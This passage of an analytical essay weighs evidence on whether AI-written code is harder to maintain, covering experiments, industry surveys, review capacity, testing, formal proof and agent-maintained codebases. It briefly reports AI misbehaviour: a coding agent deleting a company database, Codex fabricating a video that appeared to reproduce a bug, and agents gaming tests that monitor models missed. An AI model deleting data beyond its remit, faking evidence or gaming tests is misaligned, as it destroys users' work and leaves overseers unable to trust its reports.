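Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, measured that time directly in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. It ran in two phases in late 2024. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

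The researchers found no significant difference in completion time or code quality between developers who inherited AI-assisted code and those who inherited code written without AI. If AI-assisted code carried more technical debt, the people who inherited it should have taken longer or produced worse code. The researchers measured quality with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains known warning signs, such as deeply nested decisions. Their estimates suggested slightly better scores when the first developer habitually used AI, but any benefit was small and very uncertain. In the first phase, participants with AI finished about 31% faster.

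This study provides the most direct evidence on maintainability in this group because it measured the work needed to make a later change rather than a proxy. The researchers randomly assigned who inherited which code, but the first developers chose whether to use AI, so the researchers had to adjust for differences in skill. Many participants also worked with interruptions and estimated their own times. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

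This result and the Cursor study's could both be right, though they seem to conflict. In the experiment, everyone built the same feature, whereas Cursor's adopters wrote more code. Even if each AI-assisted feature is no harder to change, a team that builds many more of them ends up with a larger and more complex codebase.

Debt also takes time to build up. When the shop has two copies of its expiry rule, the interest on a change is about an hour and a half, including the risk of missing the second copy. With five copies, it is nearly six hours. Copies have little chance to accumulate when a single feature in a small application is extended only once. The consultancy Software Improvement Group similarly reports in *State of Software 2026* (2026) that AI-written Java code can get a good maintainability score, but that this becomes rarer as the amount of code grows.

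Newer tools explain less of the conflict than one might expect. The experiment mostly predates coding agents, but so do many of the Cursor adoptions, and He and colleagues found similar results for projects that adopted Cursor before and after it gained an agent. Neither study covers a large codebase that a current agent has extended for a year, which is the main case Marcus warns about.

### GitClear's figures

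Much of the public debate about AI and technical debt began with GitClear, a company that sells tools for analyzing developers' work. Its first report, by chief executive Harding (2024), covered 153 million changed lines of code from 2020 to 2023. The main measure was churn, the share of new lines that developers change or delete within two weeks. *AI Code Churn* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that churn rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 5.5% in 2023. The often-repeated figure of 7.1% for 2024 was a projection.

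These figures compare code from different years, not AI-written code with human code. AI assistants spread during the period, but other things changed too, including who was hiring and what companies were building. High churn isn't always a bad sign. For example, Devin's early changes to its own code often continued the original task. The data ends before coding agents existed, so the report is best read as an early warning.

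GitClear has since published several more studies. The latest, with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplication rose by 81% over the period, while the share of changes that move existing code, which GitClear treats as a sign of reuse, fell by 70%. Developers also made 74% fewer changes to code untouched for over a year. Harding found it encouraging that duplication and churn were growing more slowly than before.

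The study also found 47% more code that hides errors. Suppose the shop's agent makes the expiry check accept a discount code whenever an error occurs. The checkout page never crashes, so a test suite that checks for crashes would pass, but a discount code with a garbled date now never expires. Later, a maintainer has to work out whether somebody intended this behavior or the agent was just avoiding an error message.

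GitClear's duplication figures vary a great deal. LeadDev had earlier reported an eightfold rise in duplicated blocks during 2024 alone, which is hard to reconcile with an 81% rise over a longer period unless the two studies count differently. GitClear's current definition requires only five matching lines, so it counts copies that SonarQube does not. That may be one reason its results look worse than those of He and colleagues.

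Another of its studies shows why raw churn can mislead. In January 2026, GitClear reported that heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much lasting code as non-users, and 9 times as much churn. Their churn per unit of lasting code was therefore between 10% lower and 125% higher than that of non-users. GitClear cautioned that the difference in output partly reflects who uses AI most.

Other recent industry data is mixed. Engineering Enablement (2026), a newsletter on developer productivity, reports figures from more than 500 companies. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, their scores for how easy code is to understand and modify rose by 3.8%, while developers' confidence that a change won't break something fell by 6.1%. Historically, the two measures had risen and fallen together. One possible reason for the split is that agents now write code that is easy to read but that nobody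 on the team knows well.

### The 300% claim

A far more dramatic claim circulates online, attributed to the security company Checkmarx, that AI-written code raises maintenance costs by 300%. Tracing the claim leads to no Checkmarx publication that contains it. The company surveys security managers and developers, but the announcement of one such survey, *AI-Coding Becomes a Risky Norm as Use of AI-Coding Assistants Takes Off*, covers how much code companies generate with AI and how many of them release vulnerable software. A survey of opinions would in any case be a poor way to measure maintenance costs.

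Two figures that often accompany the claim, 48% more duplication and 60% less restructuring, probably come from GitClear. According to Maric (2026), GitClear found that duplication rose from 8.3% to 12.3% of changed lines, an increase of 48%, and restructuring fell from 25% to under 10%, a drop of at least 60%.

The 300% figure may have a similar history. *The Vibe Coding Hangover*, a blog post, says AI-written code costs four times as much to maintain by its second year, citing a 2025 analysis by Uplevel, another company that studies developers' work. Four times as much is a 300% increase, so somebody may have converted the figure and attributed it to the wrong source, but nothing confirms this. None of the studies above measured maintenance costs in money, and the one that timed a later change found no significant increase in the time it took.

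## Human review and stronger automatic checks

One reply to evidence like this is that Brockman's 80% figure describes first drafts, and that people and tools still decide what gets merged. Google presents its own 75% figure this way, as code that AI generates and human developers then review (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). Faults in the drafts matter much less if reviewers catch them. Whether reviewers can do so depends on what they can see in the pull request and how long they have to read it.

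### What a reviewer can see

GitHub and similar sites display a pull request as a diff, a list of the removed and added lines with a few unchanged lines around them. Part of the diff for the shop's expiry rule might look like this, with a minus sign before the removed line and a plus sign before the new one:

```diff
 def final_price(basket, discount, today):
-    if discount:
+    if discount and code_is_valid(today, discount.last_day):
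         return basket.total - discount.amount
     return basket.total
```

A reviewer can see that the new condition makes sense, that the names are clear and that the agent hasn't touched anything unrelated. If the diff also includes `code_is_valid`, a careful reader could spot the New Year fault. But these lines don't show where `today` comes from, so the reviewer can't tell whether it is the shop's local date or the customer's. The basket preview and the phone app may need the same rule, but they aren't in the diff because the agent didn't change them.

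Omissions are therefore much harder to notice than mistakes. Someone who knows the codebase well may remember the phone app or recognize that a new function repeats an old one, but a newcomer reading the same diff is unlikely to notice either.

Reviewers need some information that was never in the codebase. Atlassian's *The Agentic Pivot* points out that the conditions a change must meet may be in a ticket, the coding standards may be in a document, and an important architecture decision may be in a chat thread. Reviewers have to piece these together for every change. Atlassian sells software for tickets and documentation, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the problem is real. In one SWE-bench task, the required wording of a warning came from a discussion the model wasn't given.

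### Three times the changes, the same reviewing hours

AI can increase the number of changes much faster than a company can find people to read them. Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI's research organization now uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human researcher's workday, while people still evaluate the results. The Decoder reports that agents and developers at Google finished one complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. Neither figure measures the number of pull requests, but a threefold increase in changes is a reasonable example to work through.

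In this invented example, the shop's engineers used to produce 20 changes a week and spent an hour reviewing each. One change in ten was faulty despite passing its tests. A full review caught 60% of the faulty changes, which the engineers repaired before merging, so an average of 0.8 of the two faulty changes each week were merged unrepaired. The team now adopts agents and gets 60 changes a week, with the same share of faulty ones.

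| What the team does | Reviewing hours | Changes merged | Faulty changes merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents, reviews all 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Reviews 20 of the 60 and merges the rest unread | 20 | 60 | 4.8 |
| Spends 20 minutes on each of the 60, catching 30% of faults | 20 | 60 | 4.2 |
| Reviews and merges 20, and leaves 40 waiting | 20 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Reviews all 60 for an hour each | 60 | 60 | 2.4 |

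Merging 40 changes unread each week triples the output but lets through six times as many faults. The agents' fault rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.7% to bring the total back to 0.8 faults a week without more reviewing. If the team refuses to merge anything unread, the queue grows by 40 changes a week, and after ten weeks it would take 20 weeks to review.

The engineers could find 60 hours for review if they stopped writing code themselves. *Balancing AI tensions*, from DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, calls this a "verification tax", because developers use much of the time they save on writing code to audit the result. Even with those 60 hours of review, three times as many faults would get through as before, because there are three times as many changes.

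A team can improve on these figures by choosing which changes to review. If five of the six faulty changes are among the 20 that affect prices, payments or customer data, a full review of those 20 catches three faults and leaves three, instead of leaving 4.8. But the team has to know which changes are risky, and the expiry rule could look like a minor edit to the checkout page.

### Constant correction and neglected review

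The software architect who commented on Marcus's post reported two to three times the output at the same quality, even after counting the time spent giving feedback. The architect rarely got the right code on the first or second attempt. Claude Code shows each change as it proposes it, and the architect would object immediately if, for example, similar code already existed or the approach was inefficient. The architect would once have given many of these corrections to a junior developer.

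A senior engineer in Silicon Valley had nearly the opposite experience, according to *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* by Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work. In January the engineer told Newport that Claude Code had probably cut a week's task to two days. Some months later he wrote again to say that features he had generated with it had crashed the company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. He said the code looked reasonable but could contain bugs that were hard to spot. He said of reviewing it that it was "easy to just blow it off" when everyone was trying to work ten times faster. He now writes most of his code by hand and uses AI only for narrow jobs such as throwaway scripts and tests. Having AI write tests is also risky, because an agent's tests can repeat its misunderstandings.

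The two engineers estimated similar gains in speed, so the difference may come from how they reviewed the code. The architect knew the codebase well and corrected the agent while it worked. Newport's engineer described reviewing finished code that he hadn't written, and he called such code "famously hard" to understand.

Careful review of finished code may not be enough either. One of Newport's readers, who had recently returned to programming from management, used Claude to fix a difficult bug and then spent several days reviewing the fix. It passed a strict review by colleagues with few problems, but a week later the reader could barely explain to a manager how it worked. Checking the code for faults had not given the reader the understanding that usually comes from writing it, which a reviewer needs to notice what is missing from the next diff.

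Other readers disagreed. One had used Claude Code to build several products since the start of the year, with OpenAI's Codex reviewing Claude's work, and reported that all of them were running fine. Another said that AI-written code had run for months with no more trouble than human code. Both were working on new projects, where a change has little old code to conflict with. But a reader who maintains complicated software for reinsurance contracts had to redo most of the work they gave an AI agent. Its largest change worked for one case and broke all the others.

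These accounts come from people who chose to write in, and none of them counted faults. The accounts fit the idea that review works best when the reviewer already knows what the diff leaves out, but they can't show how common either experience is.

### How much AI-written code people check

Surveys cover more people but rely on developers' own reports. The most widely quoted comes from Sonar, which makes the analysis tool SonarQube. LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports that 96% of Sonar's respondents did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

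ITPro leaves out the word "always" when it reports the second result, saying that fewer than half of developers review the code before committing. A developer who checks nine changes in ten would be among the 52% who don't always check. Committing also comes before merging, so a colleague may still read the change later. The survey shows that many developers skip a check they think necessary, but it doesn't show that half of AI-written code is merged unread.

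The survey sample was 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). They estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, so the figure combines code that AI wrote with code it helped people write. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) concludes that a "verification bottleneck" has emerged, though Sonar sells tools to relieve it.

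Other surveys suggest that teams have responded in several of the ways in the table above. In Atlassian's survey, 78% of leaders said their teams still used the same peer review for AI-written code as before, although 74% said AI was speeding up the writing. LeadDev's *AI-generated code sparks production confidence crisis* (2026) reports that 35% of teams won't ship AI-written code because they can't assess the risk, which keeps faults out but means giving up the extra output. It also describes developers merging code they can't explain. Xia and Miller found that projects that merge more changes without review also seem to have a higher maintenance burden from agents' code.

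Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Google's findings as reported in Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

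This is good evidence for the reply that AI drafts while people remain in charge, at least at Google, but weaker evidence that people check the drafts closely. Steering could mean an afternoon of corrections like the architect's or one sentence of instructions, and an engineer can steer an agent without reading the code it writes. People may still have read the remaining 12% or so, because a person can approve a change without having steered it.

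### Faulty code, bad advice and harmful actions

Failures in production, the live version of software that customers use, show what reviewers and tests missed. But people often use "AI failure" for different kinds of events. An AI-written change may contain a fault, an engineer may follow bad advice from an AI, or an agent may do damage directly by running a command. Marcus's claim about code that passes its tests concerns only the first of these.

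The crashes that Newport's engineer described belong in that category. But he did not name the company or explain the faults, so outsiders can't tell whether a reasonable review would have caught them.

Amazon's outages in March 2026 are better known but harder to classify. Amazon says the one incident involving AI tools happened because an engineer acted on inaccurate information. If that is right, even a perfect review of AI-written code would not have prevented it. Amazon has an interest in this account because it sells AI coding tools, but it is also best placed to know what happened. The outages should not count as confirmed failures of AI-written code.

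A coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted a database. A command like that takes effect as soon as the agent runs it, without a pull request that a reviewer could reject, and every test of the company's own code could still pass. Limits on what an agent may do and backups it can't reach protect against this in a way that better code does not.

Surveys of managers don't settle how often AI-written changes cause failures. Sauce Labs' *The Enterprise AI Code Verification Crisis* (2026), a survey of 400 US executives and engineering leaders, found that 83% of organizations ran production software with more than a tenth of its code generated by AI. Sauce Labs' *AI Is Writing Your Code Faster Than Anyone Can Check It* adds that many of the organizations reporting good returns also traced incidents to AI-written code and shipped software with known defects. Sauce Labs sells testing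 tools, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. Incidents involving AI-written code also don't show that it is less reliable than human code, because if AI wrote 42% of a company's code and was as reliable as the engineers, it would still cause about 42% of the faults.

### Static analysis

Automatic checks can run on all 60 of the shop's changes without taking reviewers' time. Suppose one check catches half of the faults and the agents repair them. The team that reviews 20 changes and merges the others unread then lets through 2.4 faulty changes a week instead of 4.8. That is 4% of its changes, the same rate as before it adopted agents. This assumes that the remaining faults are no harder for a person to find, which is optimistic if the check mostly catches the obvious ones.

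Static analysis takes the least effort of these checks. In the shop's `find_order` function, a tool can trace the customer's text from the input to the database query and warn that nothing separates it from the query's own instructions, without needing an example of an attack. But it would probably miss the New Year fault in the discount function, because comparing months is valid code and the tool has no information about when a discount code should expire.

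Security companies' results show that such tools produce many warnings. Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, wrote in July that Veracode had tracked more than 100 models for a year and that 56% of their code passed its security checks. That figure doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the checks missed or how many of the warnings were false. In the C++ comparison by Mahmud and colleagues, tools that ran the programs found a disadvantage for AI that static analysis did not.

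False warnings also take up the time the tool was supposed to save. If each of the 60 changes produces two false warnings, and an engineer needs five minutes to dismiss each warning, the team loses ten hours a week, half of its reviewing time. Such a team may start ignoring all warnings.

### Property-based tests

An ordinary test checks one example, while a property-based test states a rule and lets a program look for examples that break it. The shop's rule is that a discount code works up to and including its last day. With Hypothesis, a Python testing tool, an engineer could write it like this:

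```python
from datetime import date, timedelta
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.dates(date(2026, 1, 1), date(2027, 12, 31)),
       st.integers(0, 365))
def test_works_until_last_day(today, days_left):
    last_day = today + timedelta(days=days_left)
    assert code_is_valid(today, last_day)
```

Hypothesis picks a date and a number of days left, runs the function, and repeats this 100 times by default. When it finds a failure, it looks for a simpler example of the same problem to show the engineer. The agent's three hand-picked tests all missed the New Year fault. If Hypothesis picked evenly from the allowed values, about half of its choices would expose the fault, and the chance that ten in a row missed it would be roughly one in a thousand.

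The engineer doesn't have to supply the right answer for each pair of dates, because the rule determines it. But the rule has to be complete, because a function that accepts every discount code forever would pass this test. The shop therefore needs a second property, that a code stops working the day after its last day. For most features, people can state only part of what they want as properties, such as that a discount never raises a price. And if the agent assumes that midnight at the shop is midnight everywhere, the properties it writes will probably contain the same assumption.

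AI can also propose the properties. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent read the code and documentation of 100 popular Python packages, work out rules the code should follow, and test whether it did. They checked the agent's bug reports by hand and judged 56% valid. Of the 21 reports their scoring method ranked highest, 86% were valid. The method can find faults that ordinary testing has missed in widely used software, but someone has to separate them from the false alarms. The percentages don't show how many faults the agent overlooked.

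### Review by a second model

A language model can read a diff as a human reviewer would, and it can search the rest of the codebase in minutes for the basket preview or an older copy of the expiry rule. Static analysis can report matching blocks of code and names that break a fixed convention, but a model can also assess whether a name is misleading or whether the expiry rule belongs in the pricing code. These assessments are still judgments, and the model may flag good code or miss a real problem.

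The evidence on how well models do this is mixed. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested found most of the vulnerabilities in their own code, but the models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors missed much of the test gaming on SWE-bench tasks. AI reviewers in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro were also less likely than engineers to notice weak tests, which is worrying because part of a reviewer's job is to judge whether the tests are good enough.

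A second model is probably most useful for helping people decide where to look. Suppose it flags 70% of the shop's faulty changes and 10% of its sound ones. Of the 60 changes in a week, it flags about ten, four of them faulty. If the flags are specific enough for engineers to confirm every real fault among them, and the engineers use their remaining hours to review unflagged changes, about 1.6 faulty changes get through. That is a third of the 4.8 that got through when engineers chose 20 changes to review without the model, but twice as many as before the team adopted agents.

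These figures also hold only if the second model's misses are independent of the human reviewers' misses. Code that looks right could mislead both. Two models may also share a misunderstanding, especially if they get the same vague request, so a Codex review of Claude's work may help less than a review by two people who know the shop. The evidence above doesn't measure how often models from different companies miss the same fault.

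### Formal proof

A formal proof can establish that a program follows a rule for every possible input. For the discount function, the rule is that it accepts a discount code exactly when today is no later than the code's last day. A person or an AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks each step. Nobody could prove this about the original function, because it breaks the rule for codes that run over New Year. Both the clean and the tangled repair follow the rule for the dates the shop uses.

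Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. The developers of one compiler, CompCert, had proved most of it correct, and the researchers found errors only in the parts without a proof. In about six years of computing time, they found no case in which the proved parts produced wrong code.

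The traditional obstacle to proving software correct is the amount of work it takes. Klein and colleagues (2009) needed about 200,000 lines of proof in *seL4* to verify the 8,700 lines of code at the core of an operating system. AI may be removing this obstacle. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). On 21 November, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

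Computer-checked proof is a strong answer to the worry that nobody can check what AI writes. A person reading 2,000 lines a day, about the pace OpenAI's engineers would have needed to read everything Codex wrote, would take more than 23 years to read the proof. A computer could check every step, so mathematicians could trust the result without reading all of it.

However, the Riemann hypothesis is a short, exact statement that mathematicians already agree on. The shop's requirements are spread over a ticket, a document and a chat thread, and some may not be written down. If the statement the shop proves doesn't specify whose midnight counts, the proof will be valid and the customer abroad will still lose the discount. Similarly, a proof about `find_order` that mentions only genuine references wouldn't cover the attacker's text. People still have to decide what to prove, and a reviewer has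 to check that they chose the right thing.

The proof also illustrates Marcus's distinction between correctness and the other qualities of good code. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, five days after the original. Computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The new version is about 220 times shorter, and someone reading 2,000 lines a day could finish it in 38 days. Both pass the proof checker equally well, just as both repairs of the discount function satisfy the same rule.

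A formal proof makes code safer to tidy, though it doesn't make the code concise or well organized. If someone shortens a proof and breaks a step, the checker rejects the new version. An engineer who replaced the tangled discount function with the clean one could get the same assurance by proving the rule again for the new function. With only the agent's three tests, the engineer could reintroduce the New Year fault and every test would still pass.

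## Whether structure matters if AI maintains the code

Tidying code is useful only if someone has to work on it later, and some developers expect AI agents to do that work too. Programmers write short functions and avoid duplicating code largely because people read slowly and can keep only a few things in mind. An agent can search an entire codebase in seconds. If agents can also repair or rewrite code easily, tangled code does less harm than it used to, and maintainability and architecture matter less than Marcus supposes. This is probably the most serious reply to him, because it holds even if AI-written code is as untidy as he thinks.

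### What would have to be true

Because the shop has five copies of its expiry rule, making every discount code last a day longer took a developer five hours of editing and testing, plus an expected loss of almost two hours from the risk of missing a copy. An agent could edit all five in minutes, eliminating most of the labor, but it may still miss one. If it is as likely as the developer to overlook a copy, the expected loss is still almost two hours. If its chance of finding each copy rises from 95% to 99.5%, the expected loss falls to about 12 minutes.

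The argument that structure won't matter if AI maintains the code depends less on how fast agents work than on how rarely they break things in tangled code and whether the tests catch the breakages. It also depends on people no longer needing to read the code, but in the studies of merged code, people still made most of the later changes.

Rewriting also requires a record of what the program should do. Suppose the discount function contains a line that accepts expired codes from one wholesale customer because a salesperson once promised this. If nobody recorded the promise, an agent rewriting the function can't tell whether the line is deliberate or a mistake.

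Where such a record exists, rewriting has become very fast. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that parallel agents converted 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, though Sumner spent longer than that monitoring and correcting the process. Bun had a test suite with about a million checks that worked for either language, and the new code closely matched the old, so the agents were translating an existing design. This is good evidence that a team with excellent tests can change languages quickly, but weak evidence that agents can fix a tangled program that lacks such tests. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.

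### What engineers expect

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, treats writing code as a solved problem in his own work. *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code by hand'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June he said he hadn't written a line by hand in about eight months. Once Claude wrote the code, review became the slow step, so Anthropic assigned reviews to a group of Claude agents, with a person still approving each change. Maintainability and security were the next problems, so Anthropic now runs automated routines in which Claude repeatedly improves the codebase and scans it for vulnerabilities.

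Cherny therefore expects AI to look after the code's structure, which is different from saying that structure no longer matters. He said the review agents catch "pretty much every bug", but Lichtenberg points out that a lot depends on "pretty much".

Roon, the OpenAI researcher who had also stopped writing code by hand, goes further and expects AI to make mistakes bad enough to take down whole systems, according to The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"*. Roon expects the bugs to be hard to find but eventually fixed. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system does before they are fixed.

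*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can also replace human inspection of code, partly on the evidence that scores on SWE-bench and its Verified subset rose from about 1.7% to over 70% in roughly two years. But those scores measure whether patches pass tests, so they can't show that agents would notice problems the tests miss. They also don't measure how easy a patch is to build on, because each task ends before anyone has to do so.

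George Hotz, a prominent programmer, sided with Marcus in his 2026 blog essay *The Eternal Sloptember*, whose title refers to "slop", a common name for low-quality AI output. He had spent six months trying agents, including on parts of tinygrad, his machine-learning library, and to work out how a USB chip functions. Each time, he suspected he could have done the job better and faster by hand. In his experience, agents make most of their progress at the start and never quite finish the job. He still found them "absurdly fast" for prototypes that need no polish.

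Hotz thinks the faults become obvious when someone tries to build on AI-written code "in human ways", but one could reply that agents will build on it in other ways. He expects large organizations to suffer most, because their weakest programmers can now produce ten times as much code without noticing what is wrong with it. His account is one person's impression, and he did not time the same tasks with and without agents.

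Andrej Karpathy, who coined "vibe coding", agrees with Hotz about the quality of AI-written code but not about the value of the tools. The Decoder quotes him calling the code "very bloaty", with a lot of copying and brittle design, and adding that "it works, but it's just really gross". He still believes that people who use agents well can become far more than ten times as productive.

Some developers rely on testing rather than tidy code, because agents will run far more checks than a person has the patience for. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu considers language models especially valuable for testing. But Luu also describes asking Codex to reproduce a bug and getting a convincing video of a feature working before a particular change and failing after it. Luu tried the same steps by hand and discovered that Codex had fabricated the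 video in an artificial browser environment. Luu still went on to use agents more heavily. If agents maintain code that nobody reads, the evidence they give that it works has to be harder to fake than this video was.

### Agents that build on their own code

If structure matters little to agents, they should be able to keep extending their own code, however untidy it gets. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent gets the program it has written so far and a description of the next feature, but it doesn't see the earlier conversation or the tests. The descriptions specify only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the design and build on it in later stages.

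One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. The first stage covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the program will have to rewrite much of it later.

No model got every stage of any problem right. GPT-5.5 did best, with a fully correct program at 14.8% of stages. This standard is strict because the program must also pass all the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can spoil everything after it. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests for the current stage 28.1% of the time, and the tests of the main features 66.8% of the time. Across models, the pass rate for the main features fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a stage more than doubled.

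The structure of the code also got worse. Orlanski and colleagues measured what they call erosion, the concentration of complexity in a few overgrown functions. They multiply each function's cyclomatic complexity by the square root of its length in lines, then calculate what share of the total comes from functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the shop's checkout function has a complexity of 20 and is 100 lines long, which gives 20 × 10 = 200. Ten small functions, each with a complexity of 2 and 16 lines long, add 2 × 4 = 8 each, or 80 in total. Erosion is 200 ÷ 280, or 71%.

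Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' programs, compared with 34% in 473 open-source Python projects. It rose during 77% of the agents' attempts and in 53% of the human projects. On one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The model had written a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options instead of one shared function.

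Erosion also grew about five times as much per step in the agents' code as in the human projects. That comparison is less useful, because a step was a whole new feature for the agents but only a sampled commit for the human projects.

| Model | All tests passed | Main-feature tests passed | Average erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 57.7% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 76% |
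| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 56.1% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 49% |

OpenAI's models improved a good deal on structure between these versions, while Anthropic's did not. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, are several releases behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Untidy code may explain the falling success rate, but later stages also involve larger programs and may simply be harder. A prompting experiment by Orlanski and colleagues is more informative. When they told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its average erosion dropped from 49% to 21%, but the share of fully correct stages also dropped, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If tangled code had been the main obstacle, cleaner code should have helped. This somewhat supports the view that structure matters less to agents, although the extra instructions may have distracted the model from correctness, and three to eight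 stages may be too few for the damage from poor structure to show.

A better experiment would start with two programs that behave identically, one tidy and one tangled, and ask agents to add the same feature to both. SlopCodeBench has no such comparison. The closest evidence is probably the security experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which agents wrote secure code much less often when similar code nearby was insecure. Agents copy the code they find, so at least some flaws in a codebase make their later work worse.

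### Twenty rounds of maintenance

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests longer sequences of changes, starting from code that people wrote. Each of its 100 tasks uses an older and a newer version of a real Python project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. AI agents have up to 20 rounds to make the older version pass the newer version's tests. In each round, one agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and another edits the code to meet them.

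The score after each round depends on how many tests pass. If the older version passes 60 tests and the newer one 100, an agent's version that passes 80 scores 0.5 because it has closed half the gap. A version that passes only 45 scores −0.25 because it has broken a quarter of what used to work. The final result averages the rounds and can give later ones more weight, which penalizes shortcuts that make later work harder. This is a fair way to test the reply to Marcus, since the score doesn't depend on whether a person would find the code tidy.

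Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and the models released in 2026 improved the most. But most of the 20 models broke at least one passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models avoided breaking any in more than half of the tasks. Twelve models broke tests more often in later rounds, though for 11 each breakage tended to affect fewer tests. Chen and colleagues suspect that agents finish the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones, so declining structure may not be the cause here either.

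The breakage rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use, because the agents were not allowed to run tests. A normal coding agent would notice many of these failures immediately and try to fix them.

On the tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models did better than the human developers on a check of surface style, such as line length and naming, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity. The models also changed fewer lines. Chen and colleagues plausibly interpret the developers' extra lines as an investment in better structure, but they did not test whether that structure would have made an agent's next change easier.

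Orlanski and colleagues also cite a benchmark now called *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which chains agents' work across 98 milestones. Pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. These results suggest that agents of early 2026 could not yet maintain software reliably without help, but they don't show how much of the difficulty came from untidy code.

### A million lines and Friday clean-ups

OpenAI's million-line internal project comes closest to what the reply to Marcus assumes, that AI maintains the code. The engineers never edited Codex's code directly. People could review pull requests but didn't have to, and agents did almost all the reviewing. OpenAI estimates the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Hundreds of people inside the company have used the product.

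Structure still mattered to the team. Codex copied patterns already in the codebase, including poor ones, and the code gradually drifted. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They could not keep up, so they wrote their preferences into the codebase as rules and had Codex do the cleaning. Background tasks now check for violations and open small pull requests to fix them. A person can review most of these in under a minute.

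The architecture is also stricter than a team of this size would normally choose. Within each part of the business logic, code must fit a fixed sequence of layers, from basic data types to the user interface, and each layer may depend only on those before it. Automatic checks reject anything else, and their error messages include instructions for the agent to fix the violation. For the shop, a similar rule could stop an agent from putting the discount calculation in the checkout page. OpenAI writes that companies usually postpone this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it early.

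The team accepts code that doesn't match an engineer's preferred style if it is correct, maintainable and easy for later agents to follow. The project therefore supports a modest version of the reply, that agents can maintain the structure people specify, but counts against the bolder version, that nobody needs to care about structure. OpenAI sells Codex, and its account of the project includes no figures for bugs or outages.

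### A C compiler for $20,000

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a compiler for the programming language C. The agents worked largely unsupervised for two weeks in early 2026 and produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

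The AI-written compiler still can't replace an ordinary one. It fails on some projects, and it has to call GCC, an established compiler, for one step in starting Linux on common PC processors because its own output is almost twice the permitted size. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations off.

Near the end of the experiment, new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. Carlini added automatic tests that stopped agents from merging such changes, and used GCC to locate faults. GCC compiled most of the Linux files and the new compiler handled the rest, so a failure pointed to the files the new compiler had handled. Carlini also assigned one agent to merge duplicated code and another to criticize the design and restructure it. Even so, Carlini tried hard to remove several remaining limitations but did not fully succeed,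 and attributes this to the limits of the model. Tangled code may also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

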